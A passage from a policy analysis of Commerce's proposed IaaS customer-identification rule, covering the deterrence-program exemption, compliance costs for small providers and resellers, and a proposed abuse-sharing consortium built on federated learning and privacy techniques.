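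More generally, let *A* be the cost of applying, *C* the cost of identification, *p* the chance of approval and *r* the share of approvals that Commerce later revokes. A provider that applies spends *A* + *C*(1 − *p*(1 − *r*)) on average. This is less than *C* only if *p*(1 − *r*), the chance of winning and keeping an exemption, is greater than *A*/*C*. For this provider the threshold is 30 percent, which equals its chance of winning and keeping an exemption if Commerce revokes half of the approvals it grants.

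The same figures show roughly what some of the commenters' remedies would be worth:

| Situation | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Provider identifies customers from the start | $1.00 million |
| Provider applies, and approvals last | $0.70 million |
| Provider applies, and Commerce revokes half of approvals | $1.00 million |
| As above, but half of the providers facing revocation can fix the problem for $0.1 million | $0.87 million |
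| Approvals last, and a clear standard lets providers predict the result before applying | $0.58 million |
| Provider has to build an identification program while it waits | $1.30 million |

A clear standard saves money because the 40 providers that would fail do not each spend $0.3 million on applying. The most expensive outcome is for a provider to have to build an identification program while it waits for a decision. A better chance of approval does not reduce that expense, because the provider has already spent the money by the time the decision arrives.

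The example is greatly simplified. Its averages hide how much costs vary between providers. Even when approvals last, 40 of the 100 providers pay $1.3 million, and a cautious company might prefer a certain bill of $1 million. A revocation after five years would also do less harm than one after five months, since the provider would have saved five years of identity checks. But building an identification program in a hurry might cost more than $1 million, and the table leaves out penalties. It also assigns no value to the upgraded deterrence program itself, which might catch customers who would never have paid their bills.

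The cost of identifying customers was also in dispute. Commerce assumed that checking a customer would take 20 minutes on average, which the Coalition priced at $39. The Coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each review. For a provider with 2,000 new foreign customers a year, the checks would cost $78,000 at Commerce's figure and $1 million at the bottom of the banks' range. A provider looking only one year ahead would not spend $0.3 million to avoid $78,000 in checks. The banks' figures are probably too high for most cloud customers, because each review took at least 31 days, which suggests complicated corporate clients.

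The Coalition weakened its own argument by writing that providers already have extensive experience with programs against fraud and abuse. For many of them, the extra cost of a deterrence program should therefore have been modest, yet the Coalition predicted that such a program would probably be more burdensome than identification, in which case nobody would apply however fair the procedure. And if identity checks cost anything like what banks pay, a provider would have had good reason to apply even with poor odds. At $4,500 a check, the invented provider's bill would be $9 million, so a 4 percent chance of a lasting exemption would justify spending $0.3 million on an application.

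CCIA, the Institute, and Kelly and Saade all predicted how companies would behave. None gave figures for how many providers would apply under the proposed terms or under better ones. Their reasoning is plausible, but the result depends on costs and odds that differ from company to company.

### The proposed remedies

BSA, the Institute and the Coalition each suggested changes to the exemption. All three wanted a clearer standard and a fairer procedure for revocation, but they agreed on little else.

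| Problem | BSA | Institute for Security and Technology | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum standard | Eligibility through existing standards | Published minimum elements or best practices | Detailed standards, with best practices developed before any rule |
| No deadline for a decision | A set timeline | No deadline, but a pause in the identification clock | A clear time frame |
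| No rule while an application is pending | Exemption until Commerce decides | Pause during good-faith efforts | No specific request |
| No duty to give reasons | Documentation of a denial or revocation | No specific request | Published grounds for revocation |
| No appeal | Appeal, or a chance to fix the problem | Due process, with a chance to fix the problem | Appeal and review of revocations |
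| Resellers | No specific request | No specific request | Exemption extends to all of a provider's resellers |

BSA preferred to remove the application altogether, which would have eliminated the wait for a decision. A provider would qualify by meeting key standards, such as cybersecurity certifications from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and Commerce could verify this whenever it chose. BSA said this "self-serve exemption" would also save Commerce work. If Commerce kept the application, BSA wanted a timeline, an interim exemption, written documentation and an appeal.

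The self-serve exemption would have relied on a security certificate, which may not measure how well a provider prevents abuse by its customers. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known certificate, covers how an organization manages risks to its own information. A hosting company could protect its own systems well while renting servers to anyone with a stolen card. Commerce would have needed to add requirements for spotting and stopping abusive customers, and auditors would have needed a way to check whether providers met them.

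The Institute's minimum elements would have suited the purpose better, because Commerce would have written them specifically for deterrence programs. With a list like the one Kelly and Saade endorsed, applicants would have known what to include but not necessarily how well each part had to work. A provider could have met every minimum element and still been denied the exemption if an official judged its program too weak.

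The Coalition wanted the government and industry to evaluate existing programs and define best practices before Commerce issued any rule. Regulatory incentives would come afterwards, and only "to the extent still necessary". That order makes sense if the aim is to base the standard on evidence. It could also have postponed the duty to identify customers indefinitely, which would have suited the Coalition, since it had asked Commerce to withdraw the rule. Under the compulsory best practices that SIIA (2024) proposed, providers would have had no exemption to lose, but they would still have needed to know what an inspector would accept.

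BSA and the Institute proposed different protections for a provider awaiting a decision. Suppose Commerce publishes a final rule in January and the identification duty starts the following January. A provider applies in June, and Commerce refuses 14 months later, in August of the second year. Under the proposed text, the provider should already have been identifying its foreign customers for seven months. Under BSA's interim exemption, it would have broken no rule before August, but it would then need an identification program at once unless it appealed or fixed the problem. Under the Institute's proposal, it would not have needed a program until a full year after the refusal.

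Both the Institute's pause and BSA's timeline could have attracted weak applications from companies that only wanted to buy time. The Institute tried to prevent this by limiting the pause to good-faith efforts, but did not propose a test of good faith. BSA's timeline would have limited how much time a weak application could buy. Combining BSA's timeline with the Institute's year of preparation would have protected honest applicants best, especially if Commerce paused the clock only for providers that had submitted a complete program.

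None of the three proposed a fixed period for building an identification program after Commerce made the revocation of an exemption final. CCIA complained about the lack of a grace period, but it was discussing denials. Most companies would probably have gained more from a chance to repair the deterrence program, because a repair could save them the $1 million instead of only delaying it. But some would have failed to make the repair, and a transition period would have let them avoid an immediate violation, though they would still have had an expensive year.

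The Coalition's request on resellers is the hardest to justify. An exempt provider would have saved less than in the worked example, because it would still have had to make sure its foreign resellers ran identification programs. Extending the exemption to all of them would have solved that problem, but it would also have let a careless reseller avoid identity checks because its supplier was careful, so Commerce had good reason to ask for separate evidence about each reseller. The Coalition also asked Commerce to confirm that a deterrence program need cover only a provider's IaaS products. Commerce could easily have agreed, since the text already ties the program to IaaS accounts.

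### Why Commerce might have wanted discretion

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain in the preamble why the Secretary should be able to refuse a qualified provider an exemption or revoke one at any time, so readers have to infer any defense of that discretion from the proposal.

Commerce would probably have argued that threats change too quickly for a fixed checklist. If a published standard required providers to suspend an account within 24 hours of a complaint, attackers could plan to finish in 20 hours. Some providers would do only what the list required, even after attackers had found a way around it. An official with discretion could ask whether a provider's program still worked. The power to revoke an exemption immediately would also be useful if Commerce discovered that an exempt company was knowingly renting servers to hackers.

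The Coalition acknowledged that deterrence programs have to be flexible and evolve with technology, and the Institute expected best practices to change over time. The Coalition took this as a reason to avoid prescriptive rules, but the Institute still wanted a published standard.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions that would make an AI model subject to the reporting duty, and to update them in the Federal Register as the technology developed. It could have published minimum elements for deterrence programs and revised them in the same way. The Coalition might have objected, since it argued that Commerce could not lawfully issue the AI conditions without public comment. Commerce could have answered that objection by seeking public comment on each revision, though this would have slowed the updates.

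Changing threats also do not explain why Commerce set no deadline for deciding applications and did not commit to giving reasons. An official could refuse an application within 90 days, explain why in two paragraphs, and still have complete discretion over the result. Commerce could have withheld any reasons that rested on classified intelligence and given the rest. It could also have reserved immediate revocation for providers it suspected of helping attackers, and given the others notice and time to fix problems.

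## Whether the exemption favoured large providers over small ones

Because the exemption was unpredictable, applying for it was a bigger financial risk for small providers than for large ones, even if officials treated every applicant alike. If an application cost $300,000 and Commerce refused it, a company the size of Google would hardly notice the loss, but a hosting firm with twelve employees might have to do without an engineer for a year.

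Small providers would have struggled with identity checks as well as with the exemption, because both have start-up costs. The exemption would therefore have favoured large providers only if it left small ones further behind than they would have been if every provider had to check identities.

### Where large providers had a head start

The biggest cloud companies already do much of what Commerce wanted in a deterrence program. They have staff who investigate abuse full time and software that flags suspicious accounts, so their applications would mostly have described existing work. Many smaller firms would have had to build a program first. NSTAC warned that the ability to follow best practices against abuse "may be resource dependent". It found that small and mid-size providers do not always have tools against common problems such as fraud and hijacked accounts, partly because of cost and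 partly because nobody has agreed on which tools work. Some tools may not be for sale, so a company has to write its own.

NSTAC published this advice before Commerce proposed its rule, so it was describing the industry, not criticizing the exemption. But it also suggested best practices as a basis for exemptions, so if following those practices takes money, qualifying for an exemption would too.

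Detection software also tends to work better for providers with more customers, because providers train it on past abusive accounts. If one account in a thousand is abusive, a provider with two million accounts has 2,000 examples, while a provider with 2,000 accounts has two, which is too few to build a reliable model. The small provider could buy software trained on other companies' data, if it could find any, but its own customers might behave differently from theirs.

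Small providers would also find it harder to cover nights. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, a third of the staff of a twelve-person firm. Putting engineers on call costs less, but someone woken at 3 a.m. will respond more slowly than someone already at work.

Large companies also have lawyers to keep an application accurate and up to date. Experts who briefed NSTAC thought that fear of legal claims and regulators discourages smaller providers in particular from looking for abuse.

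Finally, Commerce would have counted participation in the proposed consortium in a provider's favor. Large companies can spare engineers for meetings and would probably have had the most say in the consortium's technical choices, much as executives of Amazon and Broadcom led the subcommittee that wrote the 2023 advisory report.

### What the complaints were about

Many complaints on behalf of small firms concerned the rule as a whole or the identification duty. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, a law firm's note to clients, predicted that Commerce's broad definition of IaaS would probably bring smaller companies under the rule. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, warned that running their own identification programs might burden small resellers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, also discussing identity checks, argued that smaller providers would face "a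 much more difficult challenge" than large ones.

| Who | Point about size or burden | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Small firms lack the legal and engineering staff to comply | Identification |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | A deterrence program would probably be the heavier burden | Exemption, for providers of any size |
| NSTAC | Best practices may depend on resources | Existing work against abuse |
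| NSTAC | One briefer said that collecting and keeping customer data burdens smaller firms | Identification |
| Miller & Chevalier | Small resellers may struggle to run their own programs | Identification |
| Wilson Sonsini | The definition will probably catch smaller companies | Whole rule |

The Coalition called the exemption's requirements for deterrence programs "both so extensive and vague" that meeting them would probably be more burdensome than identifying customers. It gave no figure and did not distinguish between large and small providers.

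The Coalition's claim is hard to believe of a company that already has an abuse team and automated detection, but much easier to believe of a small host that has neither. If the Coalition was right only about small firms, the exemption would have been a real choice only for large ones.

However, the Coalition did not accuse Commerce of favoring its members' bigger rivals. It says most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses, and it agreed that providers should be exempt if they already manage the risk of abuse appropriately. It wanted a clearer exemption, which suggests it thought at least some of these smaller members could qualify. Its support is only weak evidence that they could, because the Coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the whole rule and would have welcomed any exemption from it.

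### Counting the small firms

Commerce did not know how many small providers its rule would cover. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a low estimate of 25 companies, a core group of US providers, by assuming that no American company resells cloud services. For its high estimate of 1,837, BIS added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although it acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

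The Coalition preferred a census category of more than 17,000 entities that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. This category is a closer match to renting out servers, but it presumably also includes companies that process data for clients without giving them a machine on which to run their own software. The true number is probably between 25 and 17,000, a range too wide to be of much use.

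The number of providers matters for the exemption because officials would have reviewed each application individually. Commerce assumed 500 notifications at 20 staff hours each, which comes to 10,000 hours, or about five full-time officials. If a tenth of the Coalition's 17,000 had applied, the reviews would have taken 34,000 hours at that rate, and Commerce would also have had to consult four other agencies about each favorable finding. Officials would have had no deadline, so they might sensibly have started with the companies that host the most servers. The Bureau believed four large providers dominate the market, so Commerce could have dealt with much of it by reviewing four applications while small firms waited.

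Commerce also cited the exemption in its analysis of the rule's effects on small businesses. The Regulatory Flexibility Act required the department to describe significant alternatives that would reduce those effects. The Bureau considered having no rule, which the executive orders did not allow, and excluding small firms, which it rejected on security grounds. It preferred its own proposal and described the exemption as a way for providers to reduce their burden. It did not discuss intermediate options, such as a later start for small firms or a threshold based on the number of servers a company rents out.

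The Bureau offered the exemption as relief without asking whether small firms could obtain it. It also treated any company with fewer than 500 employees as small. That puts a host with four employees in the same group as a reseller with 400, though only the reseller is likely to have a lawyer and a security team.

### The cost of each route

To estimate the cost of identification, Commerce assumed that an operations manager, at $118 an hour including benefits and overhead, would take 80 hours to develop a program and 20 minutes to check each customer, or $39 a check. It expected each firm to open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule, so the checks would take 33 to 330 hours a year. The table combines its low and high estimates for a firm without foreign resellers.

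| | 100 new accounts a year | 1,000 new accounts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule and developing a program, once | $11,246 | $11,246 |
| Checking customers, each year | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the program, each year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying the program, each year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| One-time cost per new account in the first year | $112 | $11 |
| Yearly cost per new account | $105 | $82 |

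Even on Commerce's own figures, identification would have cost more per customer at firms with few customers. The difference is largest for the initial work, because the Bureau assumed it would take every company the same number of hours.

Small firms were supposed to choose the less burdensome program, but Commerce estimated the cost of identification programs and not of deterrence programs. Its separate estimate of paperwork hours covers only identification programs, foreign resellers and AI training reports. The Bureau mentioned exemption requests and annual notifications in the same passage but assigned them no hours.

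The Coalition thought even this cost estimate was far too low. It objected that 330 hours a year is less than an hour a day, although that number is the top of Commerce's range and covers only the checks. One Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work, and more than $1 million, to set up an identification program. Commerce estimated that developing a program would take 80 hours and cost $9,440, about a hundredth of the member's dollar figure.

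Much of the gap arises because Commerce and the Coalition assumed different work. Commerce priced a manager's time for assessing risks and writing procedures. The Coalition described a software project in which a company hires an identity verification vendor, rebuilds its sign-up process around the vendor's checks and sets up secure storage for the files. Commerce listed secure record-keeping among the tasks but priced only the manager's hours.

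Commerce's figure is almost certainly too low for a host that opens accounts automatically, because its customers expect a server within minutes and no manager checks them. The Coalition's $1 million estimate may be too high. An engineer working 2,000 hours at Commerce's rate of $118 an hour would cost $236,000, so the estimate implies about four engineers or large bills for outside services. The Coalition did not break it down. Commerce also let providers choose their own methods, so a small firm might have found something simpler than matching identity documents to live photographs.

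Whatever the right figure, a fixed cost is hardest on firms with few customers. A $1 million cost works out to $500 per account for a firm with 2,000 accounts, which is more than eight years' income from a customer who pays $5 a month. The same cost is 50 cents per account for a firm with two million accounts. The larger firm would need a more elaborate system, but it would have to spend $1 billion to match the smaller firm's cost per account.

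A deterrence program that cost $300,000 would likewise come to $150 an account at the small firm and 15 cents at the large one. Fixed costs put small firms at a disadvantage on both routes, so they do not by themselves show that the exemption favored large providers. The stronger reason to think it did is that large providers had already paid for much of a deterrence program. They could have used the exemption to avoid a new expense, while many small firms would have faced one whichever route they took.

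How much this would have hurt small firms depends on which estimate of the cost of identification is closer. If identification was as cheap as Commerce thought, a small host could not have justified the cost of applying for the exemption, but it would not have badly needed it either. If identification cost $1 million to set up, the exemption would have been very valuable to the host, and a refusal could have ruined it.

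Large providers had a reason to apply under either estimate. Two million checks at $39 each would cost $78 million. A large company would automate them and pay far less, but it would still save more from an exemption than a small host could.

### Whether a modest program would have been enough

Commerce's main concession to small firms was that a deterrence program had to suit the provider's size and complexity. However, an identification program also had to be appropriate for the provider's size, according to the text in AGORA. Both options would have been less demanding for a small company, so the concession gave small firms no additional reason to choose the exemption over identification.

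It was also unclear whether a modest program would win approval. The Secretary had to consider whether a program's ability to deter, detect and respond to red flags was "sufficiently robust", and that factor does not mention size. The twelve-employee firm might answer alerts within an hour during the day but leave those that arrive after midnight until nine the next morning. That may be reasonable for its size, but an attacker could have up to nine hours before anyone responds.

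Few small firms could have qualified for the exemption if officials had expected the same results from every provider. But accepting slower responses from small firms would have given attackers a reason to rent from them. Commerce could not easily have ignored that risk, because it had refused to exclude small companies from the rule for much the same reason.

A small firm could have avoided part of this dilemma by allowing each new customer only one server until an employee had reviewed the account. With 2,000 sign-ups a year, it would have five or six accounts to review each day, which one person could do in a morning. A provider with two million sign-ups a year has to rely on software. For some small hosts, strict limits and a careful employee might have stopped more abuse than a mediocre detection model, at a fraction of the cost. But the hosts would have lost some business, because an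 honest customer who needed thirty servers at midnight would go to a larger competitor.

Commerce also wrote that the consortium "will make available tools and expertise" to help smaller providers analyze shared data, along with advice on improving their programs. This could have eased the shortage of examples, because a small firm could have learned from abuse on other companies' networks. But the consortium did not exist yet, and Commerce did not explain who would pay for its help. NSTAC had earlier wanted the task force that would write the best practices to consider how to fund their adoption by small and medium-sized providers.

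Small firms could also have lost customers if mainly large companies had won exemptions. One company told NSTAC that its business had suffered in a country that required identity checks, because customers did not want to give the extra information. The Coalition expected the American rule to drive such customers to foreign providers. Some might instead have moved to an exempt American provider that did not check identities. A small provider without an exemption would then have paid for identity checks and also lost customers to a larger rival. Nobody has measured how many customers would switch, and those who already trust a small host might well stay.

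The Coalition also proposed that the identification requirement not apply to products designed, marketed and priced mainly for individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses. Small firms could have used this relief without applying for it. The provider would only have needed a policy or contract that let it suspend customers it had reason to believe were acting illegally, which a small host could have put in place quickly.

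A very large provider could also have qualified, because the relief depended on the product and not on the size of the seller. The relief would also have removed identity checks from cheap servers that anyone can rent in minutes, which are what an attacker with a stolen card wants, without requiring the provider to run a deterrence program. Commerce would have done better to exempt a few low-risk types of account for every provider at once, as Executive Order 13984 allowed. Small firms would then have benefited without each having to argue for its own exemption.

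### Resellers and their suppliers

Small resellers were the least likely to be able to run a deterrence program alone, and Commerce classed 1,791 of the 1,837 companies in its high estimate as small telecommunications resellers. Each American reseller would have needed either an identification program or its own exemption.

Suppose a reseller in Ohio has 300 customers and rents all its servers from a large provider. A server used by one customer, a web design company, starts guessing passwords at a hospital. The large provider can see the burst of connections and trace it to a server in the reseller's account, but does not know who is using that server. The reseller knows the customer's name, telephone number and card details, but sees nothing unusual until the next bill.

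Even a reseller with an excellent list of red flags could miss this one. The reseller would need alerts from its supplier to detect it, and might need the supplier to shut down the server to stop it quickly. The service arrangement that Kelly and Saade suggested could provide both.

Not every reseller would need such an arrangement. NSTAC noted that some may have more technical data on their customers than the supplier, and some access to the customers' accounts. Many sell servers with other services, such as managing a customer's security or moving its systems to the cloud. A reseller that runs its customers' machines could notice a good deal by itself, while one that handles only sales and billing could not.

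The access that would help the first kind of reseller run its own deterrence program also attracts attackers. One of NSTAC's briefers said that resellers may have weaker security than their suppliers, such as default passwords or no second login step. An attacker who takes over one administrator's account could reach dozens of customers.

Relying on a supplier would have had drawbacks besides the fee. If the supplier replaced its detection software, the reseller might have had to report a material change to its own program. If the reseller moved to a cheaper supplier, it would have lost the monitoring its exemption depended on. The supplier may also sell directly to the public, in which case a reseller that shared customer details to improve the monitoring would be giving them to a competitor.

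Commerce's proposal would have let a company that only resells adopt its American supplier's identification program by agreement. The reseller would still have had to deal with its own customers, but it could have avoided most of the work of designing a program. The proposal had no matching provision for deterrence programs, so a small reseller had a clear way to use its supplier's work only if it chose identification.

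A small reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program only if the supplier had one, and a large provider with an exemption would not have needed one. Unless the provider kept a program for them to use, its small American resellers would have had to write their own or seek their own exemptions. A large company's exemption could therefore have raised costs for the small firms that resell its servers.

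The Coalition's proposal to extend a provider's exemption to all its resellers would have solved this, but it would also have exempted careless resellers. Commerce could instead have let an American reseller adopt its supplier's deterrence program by agreement, if the supplier monitored the reseller's accounts and the reseller answered questions about its customers within a fixed time. These duties roughly match the information each company already has, since the supplier can see activity on the servers and the reseller knows who the customer is and how to contact them.

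## The consortium for sharing signs of abuse

An attacker who rents two servers from each of five companies may look ordinary to all five. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group complained that attackers were turning to this kind of "multi-cloud approach". The member's company could see some malicious activity on a rival's platform but could not act on it. To address this, Commerce proposed the consortium in section 7.306(c), and membership would count towards an exemption.

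### Four sentences in the rule

In section 7.306(c), which is four sentences long in AGORA's copy, Commerce described a consortium "to develop and maintain privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". Commerce offered providers an incentive to join, promised help for smaller ones, and required members to document what they learned. Providers could first try out such methods in a test environment run by industry or the government.

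Commerce named no technology for this. Besides limiting the links between data and individuals, a system should keep data confidential and handle it in ways that people can predict. Its operators should also be able to change, delete or selectively disclose particular items. Deletion is difficult in the kind of system that Kelly and Saade later recommended, because erasing a customer's records from a provider's database does not remove their influence on a detection model already trained on them.

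Commerce did not specify who would found the consortium, fund it or decide whom to admit. Nor did it propose to create or regulate the consortium, so nobody would have broken the rule if the promised help for small providers never came. It also did not define "participation", so a company might have thought that sending an engineer to a monthly call was enough, while an official might have expected it to contribute data. If no consortium had existed when the first applications arrived, no applicant could have earned credit for joining one.

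Admission mattered more than it would in an ordinary trade group. If existing members chose the new ones, they could have weakened a competitor's application for an exemption by keeping it out. Commerce could have prevented this by requiring the consortium to accept any provider that met published conditions. But that rule would also have made it easier for a hosting company that works with criminals to join and learn what the other members look for.

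### The Institute's plan

Kelly and Saade tried to fill many of these gaps in February 2025. Their working group met over the course of a year, heard from outside experts and spoke once with government officials who knew the attackers' methods. They based their plan on discussion and reading, and did not build or test a consortium.

Kelly and Saade would start the consortium with American IaaS providers of every size. Major reputable providers from friendly countries could join next, which would leave attackers with fewer providers to use. Prominent cybersecurity companies would follow, because they can see attacks that run through hijacked routers and other equipment outside the cloud. Kelly and Saade would also admit the occasional non-profit that could observe attackers' infrastructure first-hand or act against it.

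They advised against making government agencies standing members, at least until someone had examined the legal and policy consequences. Agencies would instead exchange credible reports of abuse and hold briefings with the consortium. In 2023, NSTAC had recommended much closer cooperation, in a working group run through CISA and the National Security Agency. Officials and companies would analyze cases together in real time, using classified information if necessary.

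NSTAC's version has some merit, since an intelligence agency may know which servers a foreign spy service is using when no company does. But the National Security Agency's membership would do little to reassure foreign customers who already worry about American surveillance. Kelly and Saade's exchanges could provide much of the same benefit if the agencies sent information back. NSTAC's briefers said that banks send suspicious activity reports to the government and get nothing back.

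Kelly and Saade divide the work into three phases, which they call crawl, walk and run:

- Crawl: interested providers form a working group under a charter, compare their deterrence programs and set up a simple way to warn each other.
- Walk: they choose an organization to host the consortium, set up groups on law, engineering, data standards and threat intelligence, and evaluate technology in a test environment.
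- Run: they launch the consortium, operate the privacy-preserving systems and agree on how to deal with government agencies collectively.

The crawl phase would closely resemble the "trust groups" that security staff already take part in, small private circles in which people from different companies share information about attackers. NSTAC found these groups quick and useful but hard to enlarge. They depend on personal relationships, members share less once they no longer trust everyone in the group, and some volunteers do the work in their own time. In a consortium open to every American provider, people who have never met would have to share information just as openly.

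In the proposed rule, Commerce wanted to reward providers for developing and maintaining privacy-preserving systems, but under this plan members would only evaluate such systems in the walk phase and would not run them until the last phase. A provider that applied early would have needed Commerce to credit preparatory work. Kelly and Saade set no timetable, so the preparation could have lasted years.

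They would rather have an existing organization host the consortium than found a new one, because an existing organization could start sooner, and they think a non-profit trade association would be the best form. They do not estimate the cost or propose a fee scale. A flat fee would be hardest on small hosting companies, while a fee based on revenue would give the biggest payers reason to expect the most influence.

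### Training a model without pooling the data

The simplest way to build a shared abuse detector would be to copy every provider's account records into one database. That would expose customers' details and the companies' trade secrets, and it would give thieves a single place to steal them. Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its owners. In a consortium it would work roughly like this:

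1. The members agree on what to record and how to describe it, and each labels its own past accounts as abusive or honest.
2. A central server sends every member the same starting model.
3. Each member trains its copy on its own accounts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each signal counts.
4. Each member sends its changed weights to the server, but none of its account records.
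5. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and returns it for the members to test.
6. The members repeat the cycle until the model stops improving much. They then use it to screen live accounts, and retrain it as attackers change their methods.

Agreeing on what to record may take the longest. One provider might log the number of seconds between sign-up and the first server, while another records only the date. Kelly and Saade propose a master list of data fields but leave open whether every member would have to use all of them. Most federated learning so far has used images and text, which need less matching of formats than account records do.

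The method could help small hosts with their shortage of examples. Kelly and Saade cite a 2020 study by Khramtsova and colleagues in which participants improved their detection of malicious web links by 8 to 15 percent on average, and some by as much as 27 percent. In another trial, five medical institutions jointly improved a model for classifying mammograms without sharing the scans.

These results are encouraging, but none of the trials that Kelly and Saade describe involved cloud accounts. Signs of abuse in cloud accounts may be less useful to share than malicious links, which are much the same wherever someone finds them. For example, creating thirty servers in an hour may be alarming at one host and routine at another.

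### One weight and three providers

Suppose one weight in the shared model sets how strongly a sudden burst of new servers counts as a sign of abuse, and that it starts at 0.4. A large provider trains the model on 10,000 cases and gets 0.8. A medium-sized provider has 3,000 cases and gets 0.5. A small provider has 500 cases and gets 0.2, because many of its customers are games studios that often rent servers in bursts. The three send back changes of +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2.

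If the server weights each provider by its number of cases, the new value is

(10,000 × 0.8 + 3,000 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.2) ÷ 13,500 = 9,600 ÷ 13,500 ≈ 0.71.

If it counts the three providers equally, the new value is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

The result of 0.71 is close to the large provider's own value because that company supplied 74 percent of the cases. The small provider supplied less than 4 percent, and it gets back a model that gives bursts far more weight as a sign of abuse than its own experience justifies. It could retrain the shared model on its own accounts before using it, but it joined the consortium because it had too few cases to train a good model.

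Equal averaging has a different fault. The small provider's 0.2 rests on only 500 cases and may be partly chance, yet it counts for as much as a value based on 10,000. It also makes the model easier to sabotage. Kelly and Saade ask how members would stop an attacker from joining, training a local model on false data and so "poisoning" the shared one. Suppose criminals run the small provider and report −10 instead of 0.2, hoping to make the model treat bursts as a sign of honesty:

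| How the server combines the values | Share of the large, medium and small provider | Honest result | Result if the small provider reports −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of cases | 74%, 22%, 4% | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| By square root of the number of cases | 56%, 31%, 13% | 0.63 | −0.66 |
| Equally | 33% each | 0.50 | −2.90 |

Weighting by cases limits the damage here, but only if the providers report their counts honestly. The criminals could claim 50,000 cases and outweigh the other two combined, and the server could not check because the cases never leave the provider. The server could instead take the middle of the three values, which is 0.5 whether or not the small provider lies. That would protect this particular weight but ignore how much more evidence the large provider has. Kelly and Saade suggest that larger or more reliable datasets might count for more, but leave the formula to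 the members.

### Noise and encryption

Federated learning keeps each host's records on its own systems, but the changes to the weights can still reveal something about those records. If a host's training sharply alters a weight that matters only for one rare type of customer, anyone who sees the change can guess that the host has such a customer. Kelly and Saade therefore discuss two techniques that members could combine with federated learning.

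Differential privacy adds random noise to the numbers. Its promise is that any result is almost as likely to come out whether or not the data include a particular customer. In symbols, if *M* is the noisy procedure, *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one customer, and *S* is any set of possible results, then

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Adding one customer's records can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely when ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

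Stronger privacy requires more noise, and Kelly and Saade warn that noise can make the model less accurate. If each of the three providers adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its value, the noise in the combined weight under equal averaging has a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is large relative to the weight of 0.5. With 100 providers it would be 0.03, because the random errors largely cancel out. A consortium would therefore lose the most accuracy in its early years, when it had few members. Noise also hides rare attackers along with rare customers. Members would most like to hear about a new technique that has appeared in only two or three accounts, but strong differential privacy would tend to hide it.

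Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each provider would encrypt its value, and the server would add the three values without being able to read them. The members would decrypt only the total, 1.5 in this example, and divide it by three. The calculations are much slower than ordinary ones, the encrypted files are much larger, and the members have to guard the decryption key.

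Encryption hides the separate values from the server, but it may not hide them from other members. If the large and medium-sized providers shared their values with each other, they could subtract their own 0.8 and 0.5 from the total and learn that the small provider had sent 0.2. Noise would help, because they would recover only an approximate value. Encryption also makes sabotage harder to detect, since a server that cannot read the separate values cannot flag one that is −10.

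Neither federated learning nor differential privacy protects the finished model. Attackers who stole a copy could test their behavior against it until they found a way to avoid detection, then use the same method against every provider that relied on the model. Kelly and Saade suggest that consortium members attack the model themselves to find its weaknesses first. NSTAC had asked the government to test both techniques in a pilot with companies. Commerce's optional test environment would have served a similar purpose.

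### Privacy, competition and agents of the government

Companies with a shared model would still need to exchange real details. An analyst who wants to warn another company about a particular attacker has to give it an email address, an IP address or something else to search for. NSTAC pointed out that privacy laws may treat both kinds of address as personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers American companies that serve people in the Union and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue. Customer contracts often require a provider to notify customers or get their consent before disclosing their data.

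Providers could deal with part of this in their terms of service. The best practices that Kelly and Saade endorse call for terms that allow providers to share account information with other companies when necessary to stop abuse. Such terms bind the provider's customers, including attackers, but not victims on other networks. NSTAC found that companies have more trouble lawfully sharing information about victims than about attackers.

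Competition law is a concern because the members would be rivals sharing information about customers. If they agreed on whom to refuse, they could be accused of an illegal boycott, and an honest business flagged by mistake might lose its accounts with every member. It is safer for each company to decide for itself how to respond to a warning. Kelly and Saade ask whether the shared model should only issue alerts or also recommend a response, partly because a faulty recommendation might make the consortium or its members liable. Issuing only alerts would also be easier to defend under competition law.

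The worry about acting for the government comes from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state but not by a company that inspects its own servers for its own reasons. Courts can treat a company as the government's agent if officials are sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railroads to conduct. Commerce would have offered providers an exemption from an expensive duty partly for joining the consortium and helping investigators, and a defense lawyer could argue that this encouraged them to search. The argument might well fail, since providers have their own reasons to look for abuse, but it would be stronger if the FBI were a member.

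The Electronic Communications Privacy Act is another reason to limit agencies' involvement. It generally lets a provider give customer records (but not the contents of messages) to another company, while restricting voluntary disclosure of the same records to the government.

### A sharing law on short renewals

Congress had already removed some of these risks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share threat information under the Act are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, but must first remove personally identifiable information. The Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. NSTAC also noted that the Act cannot override foreign law and that its liability shield had not been fully tested.

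It is also unclear whether the Act covers the changes that members of a federated system would send to each other. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" but, as the Congressional Research Service observes, does not specifically address artificial intelligence. A model that detects abuse could plausibly count as a defensive measure, but a cautious lawyer would want Congress to confirm that.

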